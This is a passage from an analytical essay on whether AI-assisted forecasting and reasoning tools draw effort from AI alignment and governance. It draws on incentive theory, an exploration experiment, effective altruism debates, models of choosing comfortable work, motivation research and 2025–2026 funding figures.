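Khurana (2023), in *Streetlight Effects*, describes the effect as a psychological bias that leads scientists to study what is easy to study. Apparent evidence of the effect can be misleading. PubPeer is a website where readers comment on published research, and readers can more easily find faults in papers that are free to open. *Streetlight Effect in PubPeer Comments*, a study from 2024, found that open-access journals were 33% more prevalent on the site than in the world's journals as a whole, but this apparent streetlight effect disappeared when the researchers normalised the figures. Similarly, whether Abramovitch's $100 million total for forecasting grants is too much depends on how much forecasting deserved, and the two sides disagree about that.

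### Rewards that follow the measurement

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes answers to the state's basic-skills tests to improve her own rating. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the opponents can be right even if nobody cheats and the test is perfectly accurate.

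A school wants a teacher to do two things, teach basic skills and teach pupils to think. It can test the basic skills but has no measure of the thinking. It offers a salary plus a bonus for each point on the test, and the teacher then decides how much effort to put into each task. In simplified form, the bonus that serves the school best is

α = (B₁ − k × B₂) / (1 + n)

Here α is the bonus per unit of measured teaching. B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking. The teacher withdraws k units of effort from thinking for each extra unit put into basic skills. The last term, n, grows with the amount of luck in the test scores and with the teacher's dislike of an uncertain income.

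The model derives k from how burdensome teachers find their work. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers like some of the unmeasured work, here lessons on thinking, and will do it unpaid until a little more would become a burden. Extra drilling tires them, so they reach that point sooner and cut back those lessons. If C is the total burden of a teacher's effort, each extra unit of drilling reduces the lessons on thinking by C₁₂/C₂₂. C₁₂ is how much an extra unit of drilling raises the burden of the next unit of those lessons, and C₂₂ is how quickly that burden rises as the teacher gives more of them.

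Suppose the test is perfectly accurate, so n is zero, and that B₁ is 3 and B₂ is 5. If the two kinds of teaching did not compete, k would be zero and the school should pay the full value of 3. If each extra unit of drilling removes half a unit of thinking, the best bonus falls to 0.5. If it removes 0.8 of a unit, the formula gives minus 1, which means the school would like to discourage drilling. Paying for low scores wouldn't help, because teachers can produce them without effort. The school should therefore offer no bonus, even though the test accurately measures something it values.

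If practice in basic skills instead made it easier to teach thinking, k would be negative, and the school should pay a larger bonus than the basic skills alone would justify.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also examine workers who can move attention freely between tasks, such as a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and without those the job is worthless to her. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, leads the builder to focus entirely on that. With a fixed fee, a builder who takes some pleasure in the work is willing to put in some effort and divide it as the owner wishes. The fixed fee is best even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

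Pay in some industries fits the model. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus for sales or profits, while franchisees who run almost identical restaurants pay royalties of at most 10% of sales and keep the rest. The model's explanation is that franchisees also own the long-term value of the business, so they have a reason not to neglect it. Other explanations could fit the same facts, and the model does not measure how much effort a given bonus diverts.

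Applying this to AI-for-reasoning tools is an inference, which treats a donor as the employer and continued funding as the bonus. At a small forecasting company, the same few people make the model more accurate and try to win over officials. If the donor renews the grant because accuracy improved, the staff will spend more hours on accuracy and fewer on officials. The staff member at Founders Pledge thought that greater accuracy would not change any important institution's behaviour, which is to say that B₁ is now small. Anyone who agrees, and who thinks that time with officials is valuable, should conclude that donors should not reward further gains in accuracy at all.

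A defender could reply that k is negative, because a record of accuracy helps people gain access to officials and persuade them. The experience of Cultivate Labs counts against this, since its clients left even though its forecasts were good. But that is only one company's experience, mostly with human forecasters.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer does best to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. A donor could similarly pay one team for accuracy and give another a flat grant to work inside a ministry. This helps only if someone funds the second team, and according to the two people from the Swift Centre, donors have seldom done so.

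### When accurate information narrows the search

In the teaching model, the problem arises because somebody pays for the wrong thing. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that the streetlight effect can arise just because people can see one fairly good option and can profit from each other's discoveries, even without bad incentives from an employer or errors in the information.

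They tested the idea with 180 people in an online experiment run from Vienna in December 2024. Players in groups of five looked for gems in five mountains. They knew that each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, a 20% chance of hiding a ruby and a 20% chance of hiding a diamond. In one version of the payoffs, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. The players chose in turn, and each could see which mountains the earlier players had picked but not what was inside. Several players could pick the same mountain, and each earned the full value of its gem. Once all had chosen, everyone saw the gems in the chosen mountains, and the group chose again among the same five.

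In some rounds the players began with no information. In others the researchers first showed them what one mountain contained, and this information was always true.

When the players see a ruby at the start, each can earn 12 points by picking it twice. An unknown mountain is worth 4 points on average, so a player who explores one gives up an average of 2 points in the first period. The explorer has a 20% chance of finding a diamond, which would raise their second payoff by 5 points, an average gain of 1. Exploring therefore loses the explorer 1 point on average. But all five players can take a diamond in the second period, so the group gains an average of 5 points for the 2 given up. A selfish player takes the ruby and hopes that somebody else will explore.

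These are the averages for the 480 rounds in which players could share a mountain freely.

| What the group saw at the start | Earnings, as % of the maximum | Unknown mountains explored | Diamond found, in rounds that had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.3% | 83% | 100% |
| A topaz | 75.5% | 89% | 100% |
| A ruby | 67.6% | 45% | 45.5% |
| A diamond | 98.8% | 3% | 100% |

Hoelzemann and colleagues estimate that groups that saw a ruby earned about 3 percentage points less than groups that saw nothing, after adjusting for the session and the payoffs in use. The ruby groups earned about 5 points more in the first period, when taking the ruby was the safe choice, but 8 points less in the second, when they had no diamond to move to. Anyone who checked progress halfway through would have thought the information was helping.

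The groups found nearly half of the available diamonds, although the theory predicts that purely selfish players who are indifferent to risk would never look past the ruby. More cautious players were more likely to stay with the ruby.

The information does harm only when the payoffs fall between certain extremes. If the ruby were worth no more than an average unknown mountain, nobody would lose by exploring. If diamonds were extremely rare, the ruby would be the right choice for the group. If they were very common, individuals would look for them without encouragement.

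The effect also depends on how freely people can share a find. When only the first three players to pick a mountain could earn anything from it, seeing a ruby still reduced exploration by about 20 points but no longer reduced earnings. When only the first player could earn, seeing a ruby had no clear effect on any of the three measures. Each variant was tested in 120 rounds.

Hoelzemann and colleagues looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. In 1982, scientists found a moderate link between a gene called APOA1 and Tangier disease, which leaves people with extremely little "good" cholesterol. This drew their attention away from other candidates, and they identified the real cause, mutations in the gene ABCA1, only in 1999. For Gardner syndrome, an inherited disorder of the colon, early studies turned up only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and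 found the responsible gene in 1991.

Across several thousand diseases, those with a moderately promising gene by 2000 were 10.5 percentage points less likely to see a breakthrough than those with only weak leads, and the breakthrough took 1.7 years longer. The abstract gives 16 points, which does not match this full-sample estimate. A further analysis, meant to isolate cause and effect, uses scientists' tendency to study genes shared with laboratory mice first. It yields an effect of 60 points, but its comparison group includes diseases whose breakthrough had already happened by 2000. This inflates the gap, so 10.5 points is the safer estimate. The experiment is better evidence for the mechanism because the researchers decided what each participant saw.

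In the case of catastrophic AI risk, reasoning tools would be the ruby, a project with visible and fairly good results, and the diamond would be an approach to safety that nobody has found. Avoiding a catastrophe benefits everyone, whoever prevents it, so each person has a reason to take the surer project and leave the riskier search to others. The analogy is most useful here because it explains this choice without assuming that anyone is lazy or self-deceiving. The value claim could therefore be true of a whole field even if the motive claim were true of no one in it.

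The analogy is weaker in other ways. The players knew exactly what the ruby was worth, whereas nobody knows how much a forecasting tool reduces the risk of catastrophe. Hoelzemann and colleagues suggest that the effect could be stronger when information is imprecise or biased, but they did not test this. A fifth player also earned as much from the ruby as the first, but a fifth forecasting platform probably adds less than the first. People who care about their impact therefore have a reason to move on as a field fills up.

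### What is easy to score in each tool

Of the three fields, forecasting is the one where performance is easiest to measure. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between probability forecasts and outcomes, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a system gives 90% to an event that happens, and 20% and 60% to two events that don't. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, which average about 0.14. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

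Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe. If they think an event is 70% likely, they can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 90%, and 0.30 by claiming certainty. This makes the score hard to game, and a company can use it to tell within weeks whether a new version of its system is better than the old one.

The Brier score is much less informative about the forecasts that matter most for catastrophic risk. When a forecast differs from the true probability, the expected extra penalty is the square of the difference. A forecaster who says 63% when the true chance is 65% loses 0.0004 on average. One who gives a 0.1% chance to a disaster whose true chance is 1% is wrong by a factor of ten but loses only about 0.00008. An official deciding how much to spend on prevention would care far more about the second mistake. The score also counts every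 question equally, so a company can improve its average by forecasting football results and box-office takings better while its forecasts about AI stay poor. And a forecast that helps to prevent a disaster can look like a mistake afterwards, because the disaster did not happen.

The accuracy of research-synthesis tools is easier to measure than their usefulness. A tester can count how many questions with established answers the tool gets right, or check whether each figure in a table matches the paper it came from. Elicit makes the second check quick by showing the quotation behind every entry. It is harder to score whether the question was the right one, whether the most important evidence was missing from the literature, and whether the table helped its reader make a better choice. For example, a tool could extract every number correctly from fifty studies of a minor problem.

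The convenient way to measure a deliberation tool is to ask participants to rate the statement it produces, as in the British study of the Habermas Machine. Ratings are quick to collect, but they don't show whether participants still agreed with the statement a month later or whether any government acted on it. A tool optimized for ratings might learn to write bland statements that nobody objects to.

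In all three fields the thing that worries the funders, a catastrophe avoided, leaves nothing to score.

### The quarrel over charity

Effective altruism began with a strong preference for charities that could prove their results. GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, recommended programmes that researchers had tested in randomised trials, such as distributing malaria nets. In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the help, so a later difference between the groups is good evidence that the help worked. Critics replied that a preference for trials favours the kinds of help that trials can test.

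Emily Clough, a political scientist, made the argument in "Effective Altruism's Political Blind Spot" (*Boston Review*, 2015). She was concerned that a trial measures what a charity does for the people it serves but not what it does to public services. If a good private clinic or school attracts the families who are best able to complain, the government loses the users who would have pressed it to improve, and those who remain may end up with a worse service.

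An invented example shows how this could mislead a trial. A hundred families in a village use a state clinic, and twenty of them have a sick child each month. A charity opens a better clinic, and thirty families move to it. Their monthly rate of illness falls to 10%, or three families. The state clinic loses its most vocal users and then its nurse, and the rate among the other seventy families rises to 25%, or seventeen or eighteen families. Comparing the two groups makes the charity's clinic look very effective, but the village as a whole has slightly more illness than before. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing whole villages and counting everyone in them, but only if they think to do so.

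Iason Gabriel's *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* set out a wider range of objections from activists and aid workers. They held that the movement gave too little weight to equality, urgency and rights, and that a bias in its methods led it to mistaken conclusions about how best to act. On the website of IEET, a technology ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher summarised the objection about evidence as a version of the saying that people manage what they measure. The worry is that a campaign for land reform or fair elections might help poor people more than any number of bed nets, but would still lose every comparison because nobody can run a trial on it.

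Defenders said this description was inaccurate. Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017) replied to Gabriel in *Effective altruism* that many of the criticisms assume a narrow movement that applies utilitarianism to global health, using trials and standard units for years of healthy life. They argued that effective altruism's ethics, causes and methods are much broader. In *Iason Gabriel writes what's wrong with effective altruism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant added that GiveWell knew the limits of trials and tried to consider effects that trials miss. This participant wanted an example of a bad decision that GiveWell had actually made, and thought a hypothetical one proved little.

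That is a fair demand, but it is hard for the critics to meet. A preference for measurable help would do harm mainly by leaving other projects unfunded, and nobody knows what those projects would have achieved. The lack of examples is therefore weak evidence that the preference did no harm.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, gave a different kind of reply in a 2016 essay, "Hits-based Giving". He accepted that evidence from trials is a poor guide to some of the best opportunities, and compared philanthropy to venture capital. His examples included support for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poor countries, and for the development of the contraceptive pill. A donor who insisted on strong evidence in advance would have refused both. Abramovitch has since used the idea to criticize forecasting,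 asking what hits it has produced.

Open Philanthropy followed this reasoning in its grants. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, hoping to influence the laboratory's approach to safety. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. No trial could have tested either grant beforehand, and it is still hard to say what either achieved.

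These grants are good evidence against the claim that effective altruists will fund only what they can measure. They do less to answer what Clough and Gabriel's critics said about the movement's early years. Karnofsky presented hits-based giving as a departure from GiveWell's approach, which suggests that GiveWell's approach did leave out something important. The new money also went largely to causes the movement had chosen for itself, such as AI, rather than to the political change in poor countries that the critics had in mind.

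### How far the parallel reaches

Grants for reasoning tools belong to this later, less measurable part of effective altruism, because donors justify many of them by the risk of an AI catastrophe. They are attractive in that setting because they produce numbers. A grantmaker comparing applications from a think tank and a forecasting company may reasonably want proof of progress, and only the company can supply a Brier score. Critics of trials worried about a similar situation, and the Cultivate Labs founder's remark about "clean deliverables" describes it well.

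A trial of malaria nets can measure the benefit the donor wants, which is fewer child deaths. A donor who suspects that political reform would do more can still say that the nets certainly saved lives. A Brier score measures only forecast accuracy, which is the first of many steps toward lower risk. A donor who chooses forecasting over governance because its results are measurable therefore does not get the same certainty of having achieved the intended benefit.

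Suppose tests show that a forecasting tool beats the official who might consult it on about 80% of questions, and careful testing could narrow that figure to between 79% and 81%. Suppose also that the chance of a better forecast leading to a decision that matters is somewhere between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand. The highest plausible benefit is then about a hundred times the lowest, and more accuracy testing would barely change that ratio. A single study of whether officials act on the forecasts could narrow the range far more.

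The old objection to trials therefore doesn't apply directly to the tools. Clough and Gabriel's activists complained that donors preferred a certain, modest benefit to an uncertain one that might be larger. For a donor who cares about catastrophe, forecasting and governance both offer uncertain benefits. If donors are biased here, it is because they mistake measurable progress on an intermediate step for a measurable reduction in risk.

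Governance work also has countable steps, such as the AI bills that Abramovitch cited. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has used the streetlight story to criticize his own field. A signed bill can fail to reduce the risk, as can a good Brier score, but the bill is a later step toward reducing it because someone in power has already made a decision. To get a comparable measure, a forecasting team would have to count decisions that changed after officials read its forecasts.

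## Is it a mistake to choose work because it is pleasant and tractable?

Under the heading "Feels Useful When It Isn't" in his post, Abramovitch says that people forecast because they enjoy it and that they do little good by it. He could be right about their motive and still be wrong about the value of their work. The streetlight effect explains how someone might settle on the wrong work, but it doesn't show that pleasant, tractable work is worth less than the alternatives, or how much less.

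### What a motive proves

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief because of how someone came to hold it. Suppose a man thinks a bridge is unsafe only because he dislikes the engineer who designed it. His dislike is no evidence that the bridge is unsafe, but it may still be, and someone would have to inspect it to find out. Likewise, a forecasting tool's effect on catastrophic risk doesn't depend on whether its builder enjoys the work.

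The builder's motive matters to anyone who took her choice as a sign that the work is valuable. Suppose a donor knows nothing about ten projects and gives each a 10% chance of being the best. A friend who has looked into all ten goes to work on one of them, forecasting. If the friend would pick forecasting half the time when it is the best project, and only one time in twenty when it isn't, the donor's odds that forecasting is the best rise from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%. If the donor then learns that the friend likes seeing his name on a leaderboard and would have picked forecasting half the time in either case, the odds go back to 1:9.

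If a critic establishes the motive claim, the donor loses one reason to believe in forecasting, and her probability returns to its starting point of 10% but no lower. To push it lower, the critic would have to show that pleasant projects tend to be worse than average, perhaps because so many people enjoy them that the best opportunities are already taken. That may be true of forecasting platforms, but a critic could make this argument about crowding without mentioning anyone's motives.

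### Too good a coincidence

Suspicion is more reasonable when people say that the work they enjoy is also the best. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Lewis (2016) imagines Oliver, who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor says she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver replies that giving to the opera is best for that too.

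Oliver's claim is surprising because the option that is best by one standard is seldom best by another, even when the two generally agree. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but elite athletes specialise, and training for one makes them somewhat worse at the other. Chance matters as well. The fastest servers in tennis aren't the best players, because a good player needs other skills too, and among the many who serve nearly as fast, someone will be outstanding at those.

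Oliver is less likely to be right than he may seem. Suppose ten projects vary in how pleasant they are and how much good they do, with both qualities following a bell curve. If the two are unrelated, the most pleasant project is also the most effective one 10% of the time. If their correlation is 0.1 (on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), the chance is about 13%. Even at 0.5 it is only about 30%. Someone who says that forecasting is both the most enjoyable career and the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe is therefore probably wrong about at least one of those claims.

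It is much safer to claim only that the most pleasant option is likely to be good. At a correlation of 0.5, the most pleasant of the ten will usually be well above average, and Lewis accepts that the best option by one standard is likely to be pretty good by another. He also thinks it is less surprising for one option to be best by both standards when there are few options or when a handful are far ahead of the rest.

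It is also less surprising for one option to have two advantages when a single fact explains both. A reader of the essay made this point about eating plants. Animals evolved to avoid being eaten, and they spend much of their food on moving and thinking instead of growing flesh. That explains why meat takes so much land and water and why raising animals for it makes them suffer, so it is no great coincidence if a plant diet does better on all three. Forecasters could say something similar, since quick, clear feedback both makes their work enjoyable and helps them improve. This is a good explanation of why people who like forecasting become accurate, but it would not explain why accuracy should be the best way to lower catastrophic risk.

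Lewis suggested ways for people to notice when they are doing this. One warning sign is that they keep doing the same thing after their beliefs change. Someone who made forecasts as a hobby for years, came to fear an AI catastrophe, and then concluded that forecasting was the way to prevent it should worry more than someone who left a bank to build forecasting tools for that reason. Lewis admitted he was fairly confident that his own decision to stay in medicine was not really based on the merits.

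People can also check what their new reason has changed in their work. If animal charities were valuable mainly for their effect on the distant future, their supporters should favour the animal projects that affect it most, which would rarely be the ones that help animals most today. Yet Lewis found that supporters usually recommended the same projects either way. Similarly, a builder who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should make a different product from one who simply likes accurate forecasts. The first builder's product would probably have more questions about AI and fewer about football, and the staff would spend more time with officials.

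He also distrusts arguments that stop too soon. Supporters of global health sometimes say that their charities have some benefit for the far future and that direct work on the far future is speculative. But the effect of malaria nets on the far future is also speculative, and they seldom compare the two. A toolmaker who dismisses alignment research as speculative should likewise compare it with the speculative effect of their tools on AI risk.

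Critics still can't ignore what toolmakers say. Lewis compares a biased speaker to a Christian apologist who offers reasons to believe in God. She has probably chosen only reasons that support her side, so her listener should discount the overall impression even if each reason is sound. If there are ten good points for forecasting and ten against, a donor who has heard only the first ten will be too optimistic without having heard anything false. But the apologist may still know something useful, and the listener could be wrong about her bias. Toolmakers can also easily accuse their critics of bias, and such disputes are hard to settle.

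People sometimes seem biased because their job involves arguing for one view. The head of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, replied that organisers often invited her to defend global poverty as the most important cause, although she was deeply uncertain that it was. Rosenberg may likewise make a stronger case for FRI in public than he believes in private, but people who keep defending a view can come to believe it.

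Evidence about groups would be more useful than guesses about individuals. Lewis proposes checking whether people who encountered the opera first are more likely to call it best for welfare than people who thought about welfare first. Another check is whether able people tend to move from one field to the other. Lifland, a strong forecaster who moved towards scenarios, would be one case against forecasting platforms. But even a consistent pattern of such moves could mislead. People usually hear about well-known causes before obscure ones, so most converts would move towards the obscure cause even if it were no better.

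### How much does comfort cost?

A simple model shows when choosing for comfort does serious damage. All its inputs are illustrative.

In this model, a person chooses among ten projects whose counterfactual impact varies by multiples. The natural logarithm of that impact follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of s = 1.5, so a project one standard deviation above the middle does about 4.5 times as much good as one in the middle.

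The person can't see any project's impact, so she can only rank the ten by some signal and take the top one. The signal might be a careful estimate, whose correlation with log impact is r, or how comfortable the work looks, whose correlation is c. The highest of ten random draws from a standard bell curve is on average m = 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The project with the highest estimate is therefore, on average, r × m standard deviations above the mean in log impact, and its typical impact is e^(s × r × m) times that of a project picked at random.

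The same formula works for comfort, with c in place of r. Dividing one by the other gives the advantage of the estimate over comfort:

advantage = exp(s(r − c)m)

Suppose c is 0.1, so comfort is a very weak guide to impact, perhaps because people enjoy what they are good at.

| Correlation of the estimate with log impact (r) | Typical impact, against a random pick | Typical impact, against the most comfortable project | Extra output from enjoyment that would cancel the loss |
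|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | the same | none |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 26% |
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 1.6 times | 59% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 2.5 times | 152% |

If careful estimates of a job's impact have a correlation of 0.5 with the log of its actual impact, someone who chooses by comfort instead typically gives up more than half of the good she could have done. She would have to produce two and a half times as much in the comfortable job to make up for it. If the correlation is only 0.2, producing 26% more would be enough.

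"Typical" refers to the geometric mean, the usual average for things that vary by multiples. A donor who backs many projects may care more about the ordinary average, which a few huge successes can raise. On that measure the advantages shrink from 2.5 to about 2.1 and from 1.3 to about 1.2, because people who choose with less information still occasionally pick a huge success.

The answer also depends on the other inputs. If projects differ much less in impact, with s at 0.5 instead of 1.5, the advantage at r = 0.5 falls from 2.5 to about 1.4. It also falls to about 1.4 if s stays at 1.5 but the person has only two options, like Ana with her job offers. But if crowding has used up the best of the pleasant work and c is −0.1, choosing for comfort halves typical impact even when r is only 0.2.

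Nobody knows r for work on catastrophic AI risk, and nobody can measure it by counting catastrophes. A critic who says that choosing comfortable work has greatly reduced people's impact must believe that a careful person could have told the better projects from the worse ones. A toolmaker can reply that nobody can tell them apart. If she is right, the criticism is much weaker, but she can't then claim to know that her own tool is among the best ways to reduce the risk.

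### Does enjoying the work make people better at it?

The last column of the table matters only if enjoyment raises output. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, combined 183 samples covering more than 212,000 people at school, at work and in sport or exercise. After correcting for imprecise measurement, they found a correlation of 0.26 between performance and intrinsic motivation, which means doing a task for its own sake, usually because it is enjoyable. The correlation at work was 0.34.

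The correlation between enjoyment and performance was 0.35 for quality, which matters when a task takes skill and judgement, and 0.26 for quantity, such as the number of boxes someone assembles. Cerasoli and colleagues then compared enjoyment with financial incentives, using results from an earlier analysis. For quality, enjoyment had a weight of 0.35 and incentives 0.06. For quantity, incentives had the larger weight, 0.33 to 0.24. Designing a forecasting system or an alignment experiment is mostly a matter of quality, so the enjoyment of the people doing it deserves more attention than it would in assembly work.

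Comparing these results with the table requires converting the correlation into a difference in output. Suppose, again for illustration, that the standard deviation of output in a research job is 40% of the average. At a correlation of 0.34, people who enjoy the job one standard deviation more than average would produce about 14% more than average, and those who enjoy it one standard deviation less would produce about 14% less. The people who enjoy it more would therefore produce about 31% more than those who enjoy it less. That is slightly more than the 26% needed when r is 0.2, but far less than the 152% needed when r is 0.5.

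Even 31% is probably too high. The correlation was 0.39 when performance was judged subjectively and 0.26 when it was measured objectively. Using 0.26 shrinks the gap in output to about 23%, slightly too little to make up for the smaller loss. Cerasoli and colleagues also concede that performance may well raise enjoyment, since people tend to like what they do well. If so, a mediocre researcher who moves to a more enjoyable project will gain less than the comparison between people suggests.

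A second body of evidence is more damaging to the case for choosing pleasant work. In *Beyond Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, Van den Broeck, Howard and colleagues (2021) combined 124 samples of employees and separated people's enjoyment of their work from their belief that it is meaningful. Job performance correlated at 0.43 with meaning and 0.36 with enjoyment. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference may not be real. The figure for enjoyment may also be too high, because the researchers found signs that studies with weaker results were missing.

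This matters because the people being criticized believe AI could cause a catastrophe. An engineer who finds alignment research tedious but vital would probably work about as well as one who builds forecasting tools for fun. The extra output in the table would then be close to zero, so enjoyment would not make up for any loss of impact. The comparison is rough, since most people who enjoy their work also find it meaningful (the correlation between the two was 0.77).

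Enjoyment was more strongly associated with lower burnout than meaning was, with correlations of −0.40 and −0.25, and a person who burns out may stop contributing altogether. The two kinds of motivation had nearly equal correlations with wanting to quit, at −0.32 for enjoyment and −0.29 for meaning. But the impact lost by choosing the more comfortable project can outweigh the risk of burnout. If the better project does 2.5 times as much good per year, four years on it do as much good as ten on the comfortable one. If it does only 1.26 times as much, the person would have to last about eight years to match those ten.

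Shin and Grant (2019) argue in *Bored by Interest* that a task people love can lower their performance on duller ones, which seem even duller by contrast. If this applies to a small forecasting company, which is an inference, staff who love improving the model would do worse at arranging meetings with civil servants. Their love of the leaderboard might lead them to neglect officials even without a bonus like the one that led Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers to neglect unmeasured lessons.

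### When tractability becomes a bias

Tractable work is easier to defend than pleasant work. Effective altruists often compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and tractability counts in a cause's favour because effort on a hopeless problem does no good. In one common version, the three multiply:

good from one more person = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that each 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person would increase those resources, which is larger when few people work on the problem.

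In an invented example, solving alignment is worth 1,000 points, and each 1% of extra resources solves 0.01% of the problem. A thousand people work on it, so one more adds 0.1% to the resources and solves 0.001% of the problem, for 0.01 points. Fixing officials' mistakes about AI is worth only 100 points, but each 1% of extra resources for forecasting tools solves 0.1% of that problem. Two hundred people work on the tools, so one more adds 0.5% to the resources and solves 0.05% of the problem, for 0.05 points. The extra person does five times as much good working on the tools, although fixing officials' mistakes is a tenth as important as solving alignment.

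That reasoning isn't biased if the numbers are right, but the 0.1% may measure the wrong problem. Suppose the builder got it by watching her forecasts become more accurate. She has then multiplied the importance of one problem, officials' mistakes, by the tractability of another, inaccurate forecasts. If each 1% of extra resources removes only 0.005% of the officials' mistakes, one more person adds 0.0025 points, a quarter of what she would add in alignment.

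A problem can be easy to measure but hard to change. Surveyors can measure a mountain's height to the centimetre, but they can't lower it. A few months of quiet talks between two governments might remove a real danger without producing any measurable results. Someone who picks the more measurable project because it is "more tractable" may be comparing how easily she could track progress rather than how much progress each project would make.

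A builder can also count her enjoyment twice. If she works faster on a forecasting tool because she likes it, she should count that once, as extra output. She should not also rate the work as more tractable because it feels easy, or use her enjoyment to break a tie that the extra output helped create. She can check her reasons by asking what would make her leave. If she would go back to improving the tool's Brier score after learning that no official had ever opened it, tractability would not be her reason for staying.

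## Do these tools take people and money from alignment and governance?

Whether AI-for-reasoning tools take people and money from alignment and governance depends on where those people and that money would have gone otherwise. By rough estimates, funding for forecasting was about 3% of what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025, and funding for the AI tools alone was less. The people are harder to count, and nobody seems to have published a study of what the toolmakers would otherwise have done.

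### How much money goes to the tools?

The best-documented source of funding is the Forecasting Fund at Coefficient Giving. Its 2025 grants totaled $15.9 million according to a forum comment, which is less reliable than an audited total. Coefficient Giving says the fund supported platforms and practical tools, including some that use AI to make better or cheaper predictions. It also paid for research on forecasting methods, tournaments, and projects that promoted forecasting in high-stakes decisions, so AI tools received only part of the $15.9 million.

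The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026 for people who seek or give grants, lists eleven philanthropic funders. Their giving to AI safety in 2025 adds up to about $554 million, of which Coefficient Giving supplied $400 million. The compiler counted two of Coefficient's other funds and left out the Forecasting Fund, so its grants have to be added to the total before working out their share:

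15.9 / (554 + 15.9) ≈ 2.8%

FAR.AI, a single alignment organisation, secured commitments worth nearly twice as much in the same year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

The share depends on which spending is counted. Abramovitch thinks forecasting gets closer to $25 million a year if you include grants from other funds. A narrow definition would count only Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which ran until February 2026. It covered AI forecasters, tools such as fact-checkers and argument analysers, and research on whether models reason truthfully. The funder planned to give a total of $8–10 million, usually in grants of $100,000 to $1 million.

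| What counts as the spending | Amount | AI safety philanthropy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for forecasting and reasoning, as planned in the call | $8–10 million | $1.8 billion expected in 2026 | 0.4–0.6% |
| The Forecasting Fund | $15.9 million | $570 million in 2025 | 2.8% |
| All forecasting grants, on Abramovitch's estimate | $25 million | $570 million in 2025 | 4.4% |

The bulletin's compiler warns that many of its numbers are best guesses from public information, and that some money is counted twice because one funder passes grants through another. Coefficient's row covers only public grants. If the $554 million total were wrong by a third in either direction, the Forecasting Fund's share would be between about 2% and 4%. The total also leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety staff, and counting it would make the share smaller.

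Other donors may pay for reasoning tools without labelling them as such. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $34 million in 2025, 86% of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The bulletin's summary of Tallinn's priorities includes legal limits on AI and "AI assistance for human intelligence", a phrase that could describe a research-synthesis tool. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, gives to "reason & democracy" alongside AI safety. Neither label shows how much money went to deliberation tools, so the table is a better guide to funding for forecasting than for the other two kinds of tool.

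A larger uncertainty is how to classify organisations that study AI itself. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a general grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, more than the whole Forecasting Fund gave in 2025. Counting Epoch's work on AI progress as forecasting would support the claim that spending on forecasting has grown since the fund closed. But many in the field count that work as AI safety research, which would put the grant on the other side of the comparison. Epoch doesn't sell a tool for better reasoning, so the charge against such tools probably shouldn't include it.

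### Could the money have gone to alignment?

Coefficient Giving's forecasting grants could have gone to alignment more easily than most grants. The forecasting team belonged to the funder's portfolio for global catastrophic risks, and in its call for applications the team said it was most interested in decisions about AI and biosecurity. The nearest alternatives were therefore AI safety and preventing engineered pandemics. The money might in principle have gone to malaria or hen welfare instead, since the funder supports many causes and reported directing over $1 billion across all of them in 2025.

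Whether a forecasting grant takes money from alignment depends on how the funder sets its budget. If the budget for catastrophic risks is fixed, every grant leaves less for other projects. But if the funder supports every project above a certain standard and saves the remaining money, a forecasting grant takes nothing this year from alignment teams that meet the standard, although it leaves less for later years.

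Recent growth in funding makes it less plausible that the budget is fixed, at least for now. According to the bulletin, Coefficient expected its AI safety giving to rise from $400 million in 2025 to about $1 billion in 2026, and the eleven funders together expected an increase from $554 million to about $1.8 billion. If money were still the main constraint, this increase would far exceed any loss to forecasting. Alignment teams that still can't expand in 2026 are more likely to be short of experienced people than of money.

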